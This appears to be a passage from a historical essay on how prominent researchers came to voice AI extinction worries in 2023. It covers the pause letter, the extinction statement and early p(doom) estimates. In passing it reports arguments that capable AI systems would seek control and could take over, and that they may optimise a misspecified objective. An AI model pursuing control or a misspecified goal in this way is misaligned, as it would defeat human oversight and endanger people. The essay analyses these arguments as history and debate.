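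Time interviewed him that month and reported that he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT. In his essay, he wrote that he began by looking for mistakes and became impressed over a month or two. Both accounts date from the same month, and the visceral reaction may have come later than Time implied. Time also dated his public comments on the risks to May, which it corrected to March on 8 September. The error made it look as if he had followed Hinton, whose resignation became news on 1 May, but Bengio had signed the letter a month earlier.

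Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". This is the most direct claim made for the evidence account, and the dates give it some support. Hinton probably spoke to CBS on 1 March, before Bengio had said anything in public. Bengio helped with the pause letter, which is dated 22 March, three days before CBS broadcast Hinton's remarks. So neither man can have got his first doubts from the other's public statements. They could still have read the same articles and heard from the same colleagues, and Hinton did influence how Bengio later put the case. In the August essay, Bengio credits Hinton's May talk in Cambridge with explaining why machines that reached human level would soon pass it. He borrows Hinton's point that computers share knowledge much faster than people, and contrasts this with speech, which carries about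 39 bits a second.

Bengio told the story again at the World Economic Forum's meeting in January 2026. *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, an edited interview by Pomeroy and Whiting, places the turning point in early 2023, when he was experimenting with ChatGPT. He was moved less by an intellectual insight than by wondering whether his grandson, then just one year old, would have a life, or live in a democracy, in 20 years. That age is consistent with Bengio's statement in August 2023 that the child was 20 months old, which puts his birth around December 2021.

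The 2026 interview also leaves out Russell, GPT-4 and the pause letter, perhaps because the editors cut it for length. In it, Bengio says he became concerned because there are theoretical reasons to expect neural networks to misbehave, whereas in 2023 he said he had done most of his reading about control after the letter. The interview also presents his worry as what led him to work on Scientist AI, a project to build systems that answer truthfully and have no goals of their own. That same January he reported that he had become more optimistic, and credited his own research. This second change of position, in the opposite direction, may affect how he remembers the first, because someone who thinks he has found a solution to the control problem has a reason to remember control as what worried him from the beginning.

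### Hofstadter's private fears

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had publicly criticised GPT-4's predecessors GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a podcast posted on 29 June 2023, he described himself as terrified. The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes the second half. He had once thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, but was now torn between five years, 20 years and having no idea. He thought AI systems could conceivably destroy humanity, and that if they did not, they might still become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

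By then every anchor event except the Bletchley summit had happened, so the date doesn't show which explanation is right, and Hofstadter's remarks supported both. He said that ChatGPT and GPT-4, unlike earlier programs, gave him some sense that there was an "I" there. He was amazed that they worked at all, because he believed thought required loops and these networks pass signals in only one direction. (Commenters on the post objected that the network's output goes back in as input for the next word, which is a kind of loop.) But he also said he had seen an interview with Hinton and found it striking.

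His memory of that interview is a small lesson in how recollection works. He recalled Hinton saying that part of him regretted his life's work, and then, when the interviewer asked how important the technology was, comparing it to the wheel. The wheel comes from the CBS interview, as the University of Toronto reported in March. The regret comes from the New York Times article of 1 May. Hofstadter seems to have joined a television broadcast to a newspaper story five weeks younger, though Hinton gave many interviews that spring and may have said both things in one of them. (On the regret, Hinton was inconsistent himself. He told Lazarus on the day the article came out that he didn't really have any.)

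The word "changes" in the forum post's title applies to Hofstadter's public statements. The post's author notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long worked with him, describes a meeting at which he told about 20 Google engineers that he was terrified of what they were doing. Hofstadter traced his first doubts to systems from "maybe 20 years ago", and the examples that followed included Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. So his fear of AI was already many years old in 2023. The new models seem to have changed his judgement that this kind of program was too shallow to justify that fear.

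Hofstadter kept some of his scepticism. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) first reported his alarm on 4 July and later added his warning that people were deeply mistaken to treat such systems as reliable authorities about the world. The two views are compatible, since a program may be untrustworthy today and have successors that surpass people. But a journalist who had heard only the podcast would have put him on the opposite side of the debate from one who had read only the warning.

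### LeCun, who did not move

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had worked with Hinton early in his career, was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2023. He saw the same models and news coverage as they did but did not come to share their concern. On 29 March BigDATAwire (2023) quoted his tweet that he had not signed the pause letter and disagreed with its premise. IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* reported that he later deleted the tweet. In April he and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the pause in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*. By June he was calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", a remark quoted in the headline of Taylor's (2023) *Almost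 half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In November Rothman quoted him as saying that he was not scared of AI.

LeCun's disagreement with the other two is mainly about two questions. The first is how far language models can go. Bengio thought that GPT-4 had improved mainly through scale, and concluded that human-level AI might be near. In his discussion with Ng, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun doubted that scaling up language models would get there. He pointed out to Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and any cat can jump onto a shelf by way of the furniture, while no AI system came close to this kind of skill. If physical skill is the hard part, a language model's bar exam score is little reason for alarm.

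The second question is whether intelligence brings a wish for control. Hinton argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control, so a capable system that sets its own intermediate goals will tend to seek it. LeCun replies that the smartest people are not the most domineering, and that the desire to dominate "has to do with testosterone". He also expects engineers to find it fairly easy to give machines goals that match human ones. That claim would answer Hinton if true, but the testosterone remark does not really answer him, because his argument depends only on a system having a goal and a means of reaching it, not on a desire to dominate.

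LeCun's example weakens the simplest version of each explanation. The models cannot have been so alarming that any expert who understood them had to change his mind. The influence of eminent colleagues was not irresistible either, since two of the people closest to him in the field spoke out and he took the opposite view. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* reproduces a Facebook exchange from late April in which he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied by citing Bengio's signature and Hinton's "not inconceivable". LeCun was right that neither man had yet published a figure. But if an old friend could misjudge them both about four weeks after the letter appeared, they had probably not been trying to recruit him in private.

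LeCun's job at Meta, which was building its own language models, probably doesn't explain his calm by itself, since Hinton started to worry while he was still at Google. Either man's employer may have affected how forcefully he spoke.

### How far to trust the recollections

Hinton's theory of memory applies to his own account of when he changed his mind. He told Rothman that people remember by reconstructing events, and gave the example of John Dean, the White House lawyer who described his conversations with President Nixon before he knew they had been taped. Dean mixed up who had said what, but Hinton said "the gist of it was all right".

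The accounts from 2023 seem to have failed in the same way. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter each say consistently that language models turned out to be more capable than they had thought possible so soon. But their accounts vary on details a chronology needs, such as which model changed their minds, in which month, and whether the change was sudden or slow. Hinton called it sudden in one interview, and Time called it slow. Interviewers add to the variation, since a profile reads better with a moment of revelation, and a joke about Fox News is easier to tell than a comparison of copying speeds.

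Accounts given soon after the event tend to be more reliable. Bengio made his remark about what he would have done a year earlier within about a week of signing, before he had retold the story often enough for his version to become fixed. His essay came about four months later, but he wrote it himself, partly to correct others. He opens it by rejecting a BBC headline of 31 May that described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, words he says he never used. The 2026 interview is the least reliable source for dates, but the detail that could be checked, the grandson's age, was correct, so a late account can still be useful.

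Some dated records show the latest point at which a person can have changed their mind, without relying on anyone's memory. Whatever Hinton later said about GPT-4, he had told CBS of his shorter forecast by 25 March, and probably by 1 March. Bengio's signature sets a similar limit for him. Such a limit can be misleading on its own. Without Mitchell's book, a reader would place the start of Hofstadter's fears in the spring of 2023, when he had already been frightened for at least nine years.

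A more serious difficulty is that people are likely to remember evidence better than the influence of other people. It is also more flattering for a scientist to say that a model's abilities changed his mind than that he spoke up because his friends had, and he may not even know that they influenced him. Hinton and Bengio both credit the models, which is what one would expect if the models had persuaded them, but also roughly what one would expect if they had partly followed the mood around them. Bengio acknowledges in his essay that cognitive biases are most likely still at work in his own thinking, but he does not say which ones, or whether they made him more worried or less.

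A few statements run against this tendency and therefore deserve extra weight. Hofstadter volunteered that Hinton's interview had struck him, when he could have mentioned only the models. Hinton volunteered that working for Google had made him censor himself, which helps explain when he spoke and how strongly but doesn't show when he began to worry.

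## How the two open letters were written, signed and published

The signatures on the two open letters of 2023 are weaker evidence than they look, although they were recorded at the time and don't rely on memory. The organisers chose the wording and decided when to ask for signatures. Hundreds of people signed the pause letter before it was made public, and in late March unknown people added false names to the list.

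### Who wrote the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) two days after the letter reached the press. According to the FAQs, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups that work on AI. Everyone else heard about the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

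The advisers had therefore committed themselves some time before their names appeared. Bengio, for example, had helped with the drafting before he signed on 29 March. For everyone else, the institute's request was by definition a social trigger. It set the date on which they spoke but need not have changed what they believed. A researcher who had been alarmed since December and a colleague who had hardly thought about the subject could have received the same request and agreed to it on the same day.

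Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, explained his purpose six months later to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He believed there was a great deal of "pent up anxiety" about AI among people who kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. His main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he said he had never expected an immediate pause. Yet his institute had asked for one in March, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. By September there had been plenty of discussion and no pause, so hindsight may have influenced how Tegmark described his goal. But signatories interviewed in April and May had not expected a pause either, which makes his account easier to believe.

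If he described his aim accurately, the institute was trying to make it easier for people to voice a worry they already had, which is the effect that the social account of 2023 depends on. Tegmark also gave a reason based on evidence. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought that a machine with enough language and common knowledge to fool a human was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". As he tells it, GPT-4 alarmed the organisers, who then gave other people an occasion to speak.

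### When the drafting began

No published account says when "Pause Giant AI Experiments" was finished. The letter uses GPT-4 as a benchmark, so it cannot have reached its final form before OpenAI released that model on 14 March 2023. It is dated 22 March.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students who interviewed early signatories that spring, seem to give an earlier date. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they write that the institute approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry personally and received their signatures "weeks before the letter was published". They give 22 March as the publication date. Most people would read "weeks" as at least two, and two weeks before 22 March is 8 March, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Two weeks before 29 March, when the letter reached the press, is 15 March, the day after the release. In that case, the institute would have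 had about a day to write the letter, consult its advisers and send it out.

Struckman and Kupiec may have used the word loosely, and the signatures may have come in during the two weeks after the release. Or the institute may have started with an earlier text that either named no model or named GPT-4 before its release. An earlier text could have named GPT-4 because many people had guessed in February that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was running on it.

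If the institute was collecting signatures in early March, its campaign began before GPT-4 came out, and the release gave the letter its benchmark but did not prompt it. If it wrote the whole letter after 14 March, it gathered hundreds of eminent signatories in about two weeks, which looks much more like a reaction to the model. The loose reading seems likelier to me, because two students writing in May had little reason to be exact about dates. They asked signatories when and how they had first heard of the letter, and the answers could settle the matter, but their paper does not report them. Tegmark did not tell Albergotti when drafting began, and the institute's FAQ does not give a date either.

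### A changed draft and false names

The letter existed in at least two versions. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted the institute as asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". That clause does not appear in the published letter or in the copy that Stein-Perlman posted at 04:04 on 29 March. OpenAI told WIRED that it was not training GPT-5, and that night the magazine added a note explaining that an earlier draft had contained an error.

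WIRED had probably received the draft under embargo, meaning it saw the text early and agreed to hold its story until a set time. The institute must have corrected the text before 04:04 on the 29th. Anyone who had signed the uncorrected version had endorsed a claim about OpenAI that the institute then withdrew.

Altman brought up the mistake in mid-April, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the letter at an MIT event. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He said the company was not training it and would not "for some time". Gizmodo reports that he called the letter "sort of silly" on that point. He was right about the draft, but the published letter had dropped the claim about two weeks earlier.

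His complaint about nuance does apply to the published letter, which never defines "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute responded in its FAQ that most researchers accept the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. Signatories who had only the letter would not have seen this explanation.

Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people then added false names "maliciously", as the institute put it. Pirate Wires reported that Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list during this period. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, confirmed by email that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake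 Signatures'*, which cites the Guardian, also lists China's president, Xi Jinping, and LeCun as false signatories.

By 10:01 on 29 March, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had noticed that the sign-up page now asked people to validate their email addresses. Two days later, the institute vouched for the signatories at the top of the list, but not for everyone below them.

For a few hours or days, then, the list included false signatures that looked like changes of position. A researcher who saw it before the embargo ended could have concluded that the head of OpenAI wanted to halt his own company's next model. If she had been hesitating to sign, the forged signature might have persuaded her.

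The reported numbers of signatories also differ. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) gave that total at 6:34 a.m. New York time on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800, while the institute claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter. Reuters probably counted the names on the published list, and the institute probably counted everyone who had filled in the form, including people whose signatures it had not yet checked. The institute's FAQ, also dated 31 March, gives over 1,800 for chief executives alone, but the institute kept updating that page, so the figure may have been added later.

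Kahn's number is the most useful of these for establishing timing. Newspapers had barely begun to cover the letter when he published, so most of those 1,100 people must have signed because the institute had asked them or because they had seen the leaked page.

Ken Holstein, an early signatory who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, probably signed by 28 March. He asked the institute to remove his name a day after signing, as scientists argued over what they should demand, and WIRED had reported his request by 10:40 p.m. on 29 March. He told the magazine he worried that the industry was moving too fast for regulators, and he gave no sign that his view of the danger had changed.

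### What early signatories said they meant

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know why people had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they expected people to notice a message from their own university. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 of the respondents, and others filled in a form.

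Nearly all the dated interviews and replies are from between 20 April and 8 May 2023. One is dated 23 March, before the letter was in the news, but this is probably a mistake, since the survey reportedly lasted three weeks.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

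They signed anyway, usually to draw attention to something else. Nearly all of them worried about jobs. Vardi also feared that AI would make phishing emails more numerous and more convincing. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, and he wanted people to deal with the danger they already faced. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, objected to companies releasing products they did not understand, which he called "bad engineering", and hoped to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious.

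A few did fear human extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind. That figure is his threshold for action. He did not estimate the actual chance, though a journalist in a hurry could easily have reported the figure as an estimate.

Some respondents also explained how much the other signatories had mattered to them. Baeza-Yates saw that "given the main signatories" the letter could have a public impact, and Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Both men openly acknowledged this social influence, but it differs from an information cascade. They signed because they thought famous names would get the letter noticed, not because those names had persuaded them that AI was more dangerous.

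The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. They wrote it for an MIT course, and no journal had peer-reviewed it. The sample is tiny and includes only people who chose to reply. Signatories with reservations may have been keener to respond than those who fully agreed with the letter, or busy people of either kind may have ignored the email. The timing may also have skewed the answers. By late April, critics had spent three weeks calling the letter hype, and a signatory who had been frightened in March might by then have preferred to discuss less dramatic risks such as phishing. Every interviewee also approved how the paper represented them, which guards against misquotation but gave them a chance to tone down what they had said.

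MIT News quotes the WIRED journalist Will Knight, who wrote of the letter's signatories that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". Thirty-seven replies cannot establish that about a list that passed 50,000 names within two months, but a few clear examples are enough to show that a person could sign without believing in a coming catastrophe. Vardi and the Texas computer scientist Peter Stone are two such examples. Stone spoke to WIRED on the day the letter came out, before anyone had criticised him for signing.

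A signature is evidence of a belief only to the extent that people who hold the belief are more likely to sign than people who do not. As an invented example, suppose an organiser writes to 200 researchers, of whom 100 think AI might well cause a catastrophe and 100 do not. Sixty of those worried about catastrophe sign. The rest refuse because they dislike the idea of a pause or do not want to embarrass an employer, both reasons that Hinton gave. Forty of the other 100 also sign, because they are concerned about misinformation or jobs. Learning that someone signed then raises the probability that they are worried about catastrophe only from 50 to 60 per cent. In reality, some people worried about catastrophe did decline to sign, and some signatories had other concerns instead.

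The date of a signature is even weaker evidence, because people signed when the institute's message arrived or when they opened the web page, which could have been months after they formed a view.

### One sentence in May

The Center for AI Safety designed the extinction statement to avoid these problems. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported in the New York Times that the 22-word sentence was meant to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies but shared a general concern. Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Times that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The March letter contained many such details, including the length of the pause, the undefined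 limit and the call for government intervention.

According to Roose, the center first showed the statement to a few eminent experts, including Hinton. The statement then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed it. This order could have influenced employees, since anyone who received the statement after Hinton had agreed to it would have had a reason to take it seriously and some protection if a manager complained. Roose did not quote any employees, so his account doesn't show whether anyone reasoned this way.

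Roose did not name the person who first proposed the statement or say when it began to circulate. If Hinton kept to the rule he had followed in March, of not criticising companies until he had left Google, he signed no more than about a month before publication. But the statement criticises no company, so he could have agreed to it earlier.

More than 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement by 30 May. The center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, presumably because false names had appeared on the March letter, and published the statement and signatures on the same day. No false names seem to have appeared. Signatories from outside AI included the environmental campaigner Bill McKibben, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and Martin Hellman, a Turing Award winner best known for his work in cryptography.

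The table compares nine well-known people.

| Person | Pause letter (March) | Extinction statement (by 30 May) |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Andrew Barto | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Steve Wozniak | Signed | Did not sign |
| Sam Altman | Did not sign; someone added his name falsely | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed |
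| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Did not sign; someone added his name falsely | Did not sign |

The difference in wording is the simplest explanation for Altman's two decisions. In April he had complained about where the letter placed the pause, and the May statement didn't call for one, so his signature doesn't indicate a change of position. Musk's and Wozniak's absence in May is harder to interpret. Musk had warned about runaway AI for years and probably still believed in the danger, so perhaps the center never asked him.

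On 27 April, between the two letters, Struckman and Kupiec interviewed Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). He described a problem he had already discussed in the last section of that book. A system will optimise the objective its designers specify, which may not be the one they wanted, and they cannot know in advance what it will settle on. He was also unhappy that companies let the public try out systems in a way that no civil engineer would allow with a new kind of bridge. He signed the extinction statement a month later, in May, for a reason that predated ChatGPT.

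In the invented example, a sentence that mentions only extinction would probably attract far fewer people whose real concern was phishing or jobs. If 60 of the 100 worried researchers and only five of the others signed it, 92 per cent of the signatories would be worried about catastrophe. A signature in May is therefore better evidence of that worry than one in March, but it doesn't show how large the signatory thought the risk was. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign honestly, since governments also prepare for unlikely pandemics, and so could someone who put it at one in two. The statement doesn't give a time span either.

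### Had the signatories been worried in private?

Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He told Roose that people, even within AI, wrongly believed there were just a handful of "doomers", when many researchers would express concern if asked privately. That September, Tegmark said much the same about the pause letter. If both were right, many signatories were worried well before they signed, and the letters changed what they were willing to say.

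Both men had an interest in this version because they run organisations that try to persuade people that AI is dangerous, and a large silent group of worried experts helps their case. Understandably, neither named anyone who had confided in him, so nobody else can check how many there were.

Hendrycks's term "coming-out" is an exaggeration for the chief executives. The pause letter quoted OpenAI's published view that the most advanced laboratories might at some point need to limit the growth of their computing power. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI and a signatory in March, told WIRED that the people making these systems "have themselves said they could be an existential threat". The Future of Life Institute also noted in its FAQ that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had publicly acknowledged the risks. The term fits ordinary employees better, since few of them had a public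 platform before May and most had to consider their employer.

Hendrycks had also spoken publicly before the statement. On 31 March he defended the pause letter, which had cited his work, and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, meaning unlikely ones with devastating consequences. That was 17 days after GPT-4's public release and 60 days before his own organisation's statement. Using the statement's date for his response to the model would therefore place it two months too late.

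### The meetings with governments

Several of the statement's best-known signatories spent May talking to politicians before it appeared. Roose reported that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to discuss regulating AI. Altman then warned a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for government intervention. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the same three executives at Downing Street on 24 May. Around then, Altman and two colleagues published a post calling for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to control the use of nuclear weapons.

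Altman's signature on 30 May was therefore at least his third public warning in two weeks. In the Senate he had argued for specific rules, including licences for companies that build the largest models. The statement described the danger in the strongest terms of the three warnings, but it was the least forceful about what to do and committed him to nothing in particular.

The order of events does not show that the pause letter caused the meetings, or that the meetings caused the statement. Tegmark came close to crediting the letter with the meetings when he told Albergotti that after it "you started getting hearings in the Senate". Altman did testify after the letter, 48 days after it reached the press. But he ran the company behind a product that about 100 million people were using, so senators would very likely have wanted to question him anyway.

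The institute claimed similar effects in the letter's first week. Its FAQ describes the letter as adding to a momentum that went "far beyond FLI's efforts", and lists a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. WIRED's first report on the letter shows that the complaint was already planned. Marc Rotenberg, who directed the center, had signed the letter, and his website was announcing the complaint when the letter came out, so neither need have caused the other.

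The meetings may still have influenced the statement's timing. An executive who had already asked senators for regulation risked little by signing a one-sentence statement, whatever they believed, and one who had discussed the subject with a president could hardly have called it science fiction.

### Commercial motives

Critics accused both sets of signatories of serving their own interests, but in different ways. With the March letter, the suspicion fell on Musk, who had asked OpenAI to stop for six months while he was preparing to compete with it. He had helped to found OpenAI and been its biggest early donor, then broke with it in 2018. His foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (Reuters first called it the primary donor and later corrected this). In mid-April, a commenter under Stein-Perlman's post added a news report that Musk had registered a company called X.AI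 in Nevada on 9 March, and had since secured thousands of processors and begun recruiting from rival laboratories. The registration came five days before GPT-4's release and 13 days before the date on the letter.

Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow the competition "quite hilarious". He told Reuters that Musk had played no part in the drafting and that the letter was not about one company. Tegmark's reply answers the charge against the institute but does not explain why Musk signed. Musk's reasons have no bearing on Vardi's or Winfield's, since neither was building a chatbot.

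Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's work on ethical AI, was one of several researchers who objected after finding their own work cited in the letter. She thought its drafters took many questionable ideas for granted and so set priorities that favored the institute's supporters over people AI was already harming. Tegmark replied that citing researchers implied only that they supported the sentence in question, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Kahn, predicted that the letter would help the companies it was supposed to restrain by adding to the hype about their products.

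That last argument became the main one in May, when the companies' own leaders were signing. Meyer thought the lack of detail must have appealed strongly to Altman and to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The sentence made their technology sound powerful and proposed nothing that could limit their options. The linguist Emily Bender, who had also attacked the March letter, tweeted that people should worry about the harm companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

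The pattern of signatures fits Meyer's suspicion. Altman and Hassabis did not sign in March, when signing would have meant stopping work on the next model, but they did in May, when it committed them to nothing. Other facts fit less well. Meta was also building language models and had as much to gain from making them sound powerful, yet none of its leaders signed. McKibben signed although he had no product to sell and had reason to fear that AI would distract people from climate change. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped people might deal with one of these problems in time. Altman had also put forward concrete proposals, in the Senate and in OpenAI's post, but his support for licensing does not prove that he was disinterested, because a rich company can afford a licence more easily than a small rival can.

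An executive who sincerely feared extinction might have made the same two choices. A laboratory that stops while its rivals carry on gives up its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. The institute conceded much of this in its FAQ, guessing that the laboratories would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to begin one. Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist who signed in March, thought a pause was unlikely for a similar reason. He told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world" but did not trust one another to stop.

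## The numerical probabilities given in 2023, and what prompted each

The extinction statement showed who was worried about AI, but not how worried they were. By mid-2023, experts were asking each other "What's your p(doom)?", partly as a joke, according to *AI's dark in-joke* (ABC News, Australia, 2023). The article described the answer as a person's best guess at the chance that AI turns on humanity, either of its own accord or because someone deploys it against people, but most people who gave a number that year were answering a different question.

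The numbers of four speakers can be dated and defined fairly closely.

| Speaker | Said or written | Published | Number | Event and time span | What prompted it | Earlier number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 6 March | 6 March | About 2% | The race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction; no end date | Another blogger's question | None that was a forecast |
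| Scott Alexander | Dated 13 March | Apparently 14 March | About 33% | AI kills humanity; no end date | His own essay, in a running debate | None known |
| Paul Christiano, on a podcast | By 22 April | 22 April | 10–20% | AI takes over and many or most people die; no end date | The interviewers' question | 10–20%, in circulation by 13 March |
| Christiano, same podcast | By 22 April | 22 April | "50-50" | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | The same question | None for this event |
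| Christiano, in writing | Late April | Late April | 22%, 20% and 46% | Three different events, set out below | Listeners had misread the podcast figures | As above |
| Yoshua Bengio | By mid-July | 14 July | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic"; no end date given | A radio programme about p(doom) | None known |

### Aaronson's two uses of 2 per cent

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, was spending the year at OpenAI, where he had been designing a hidden statistical signal to mark text as machine-written. In late February 2023, the week after Bing's chatbot told Roose it loved him, Aaronson asked in *Should GPT exist?* how large a risk of existential catastrophe he would accept if everyone could then learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this maximum a person's "Faust parameter" and wrote that his own might be as high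 as 0.02.

The 2 per cent is the risk Aaronson would accept in exchange for knowing everything. Someone who would accept that risk may believe that the actual risk is a tenth of a per cent, or 30 per cent. James Koppel's 1 per cent, in the interviews with signatories of the pause letter, was the same kind of figure. The second reader to comment, at 2:16 in the morning on 22 February, saw the difference. He argued that nobody could reasonably put the actual probability below about 0.3, and asked Aaronson for an explicit number. Other readers took the 2 per cent for a forecast, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI, asked Aaronson why he thought the probability was "merely" 2 per cent.

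Aaronson wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* on 6 March, the eve of the Jewish festival of Purim. He said he had never made the forecast people credited him with, then gave a probability of about 2 per cent that the generative AI race would play "a central causal role" in the extinction of humanity. He gave a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central role in saving humanity.

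The February figure is a level of acceptable risk, and the March figure is a forecast. They may match by coincidence, but it seems at least as likely that Mowshowitz's question moved the answer towards 2, since people asked to defend a figure often give one close to it.

Aaronson wrote that even before AI he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else, far above 2 per cent. He also expected AI to be involved somehow in any catastrophe that did happen, because it would by then be part of everything people do. If Mowshowitz had asked for the chance of a catastrophe in which AI played some part, Aaronson would have given a much larger number.

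Aaronson's forecast was low mainly because he doubted the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so that a machine far cleverer than Einstein might care only about making paperclips. He allowed that such a machine was possible but thought it would take some effort to build. He argued that education tends to improve people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. JimV, a reader who largely agreed with the post, pointed out a weakness in this analogy between people and AI. Evolution gave people their drives, including empathy, whereas engineers will have to choose an AI's drives, and education may improve only those who already have suitable drives.

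Aaronson wrote eight days before OpenAI released GPT-4. He worked at the company and may already have known about the model, but he did not mention it. He did mention a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area the week before, on which friends repeatedly asked why he was not more terrified. He thought that recent progress had proved many sceptics wrong about AI, so the models had clearly affected his view of the technology, but it was his friends' questions that prompted him to give a number. He does not seem to have been very confident in it. About four weeks later, in *Quips are what I’ve got*, Aaronson (2023) wrote that he had no belief system with which to decide matters as large as whether AI progress should pause.

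### Alexander, the day before GPT-4

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave his estimate a week after Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). The post is dated 13 March and seems to have reached readers on the 14th, the day GPT-4 was released. Alexander finished it before the release, since he wrote in it that GPT-4 "will probably be better still" than GPT-3. Sorting statements by publication date would therefore wrongly count it as a same-day reaction.

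Alexander's post joined a debate that had several participants, and it referred readers to related arguments by Katja Grace and Will Eden. Its title is similar to Aaronson's, and his 2 per cent comes first in its list of other people's figures. The list runs from lowest to highest, however, so his place at the top is not evidence that the post was a reply to him.

Alexander's list is the best record of the numbers in circulation before GPT-4. Besides Aaronson, it includes the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3 per cent, Christiano at 10 to 20 per cent, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35 per cent, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at 50 per cent on what Alexander called a somewhat related question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, "seems to think" more than 90 per cent. The list also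 has two group figures, one of them from a survey of machine learning researchers. Six named people therefore had a number attached to them before the two open letters and the Hinton story. Alexander added that he could think of few others who were both well known and on record with a figure.

He gave these numbers without definitions. Aaronson had taken several paragraphs to explain which event his 2 per cent referred to, but a week later the number appeared in a column without that explanation.

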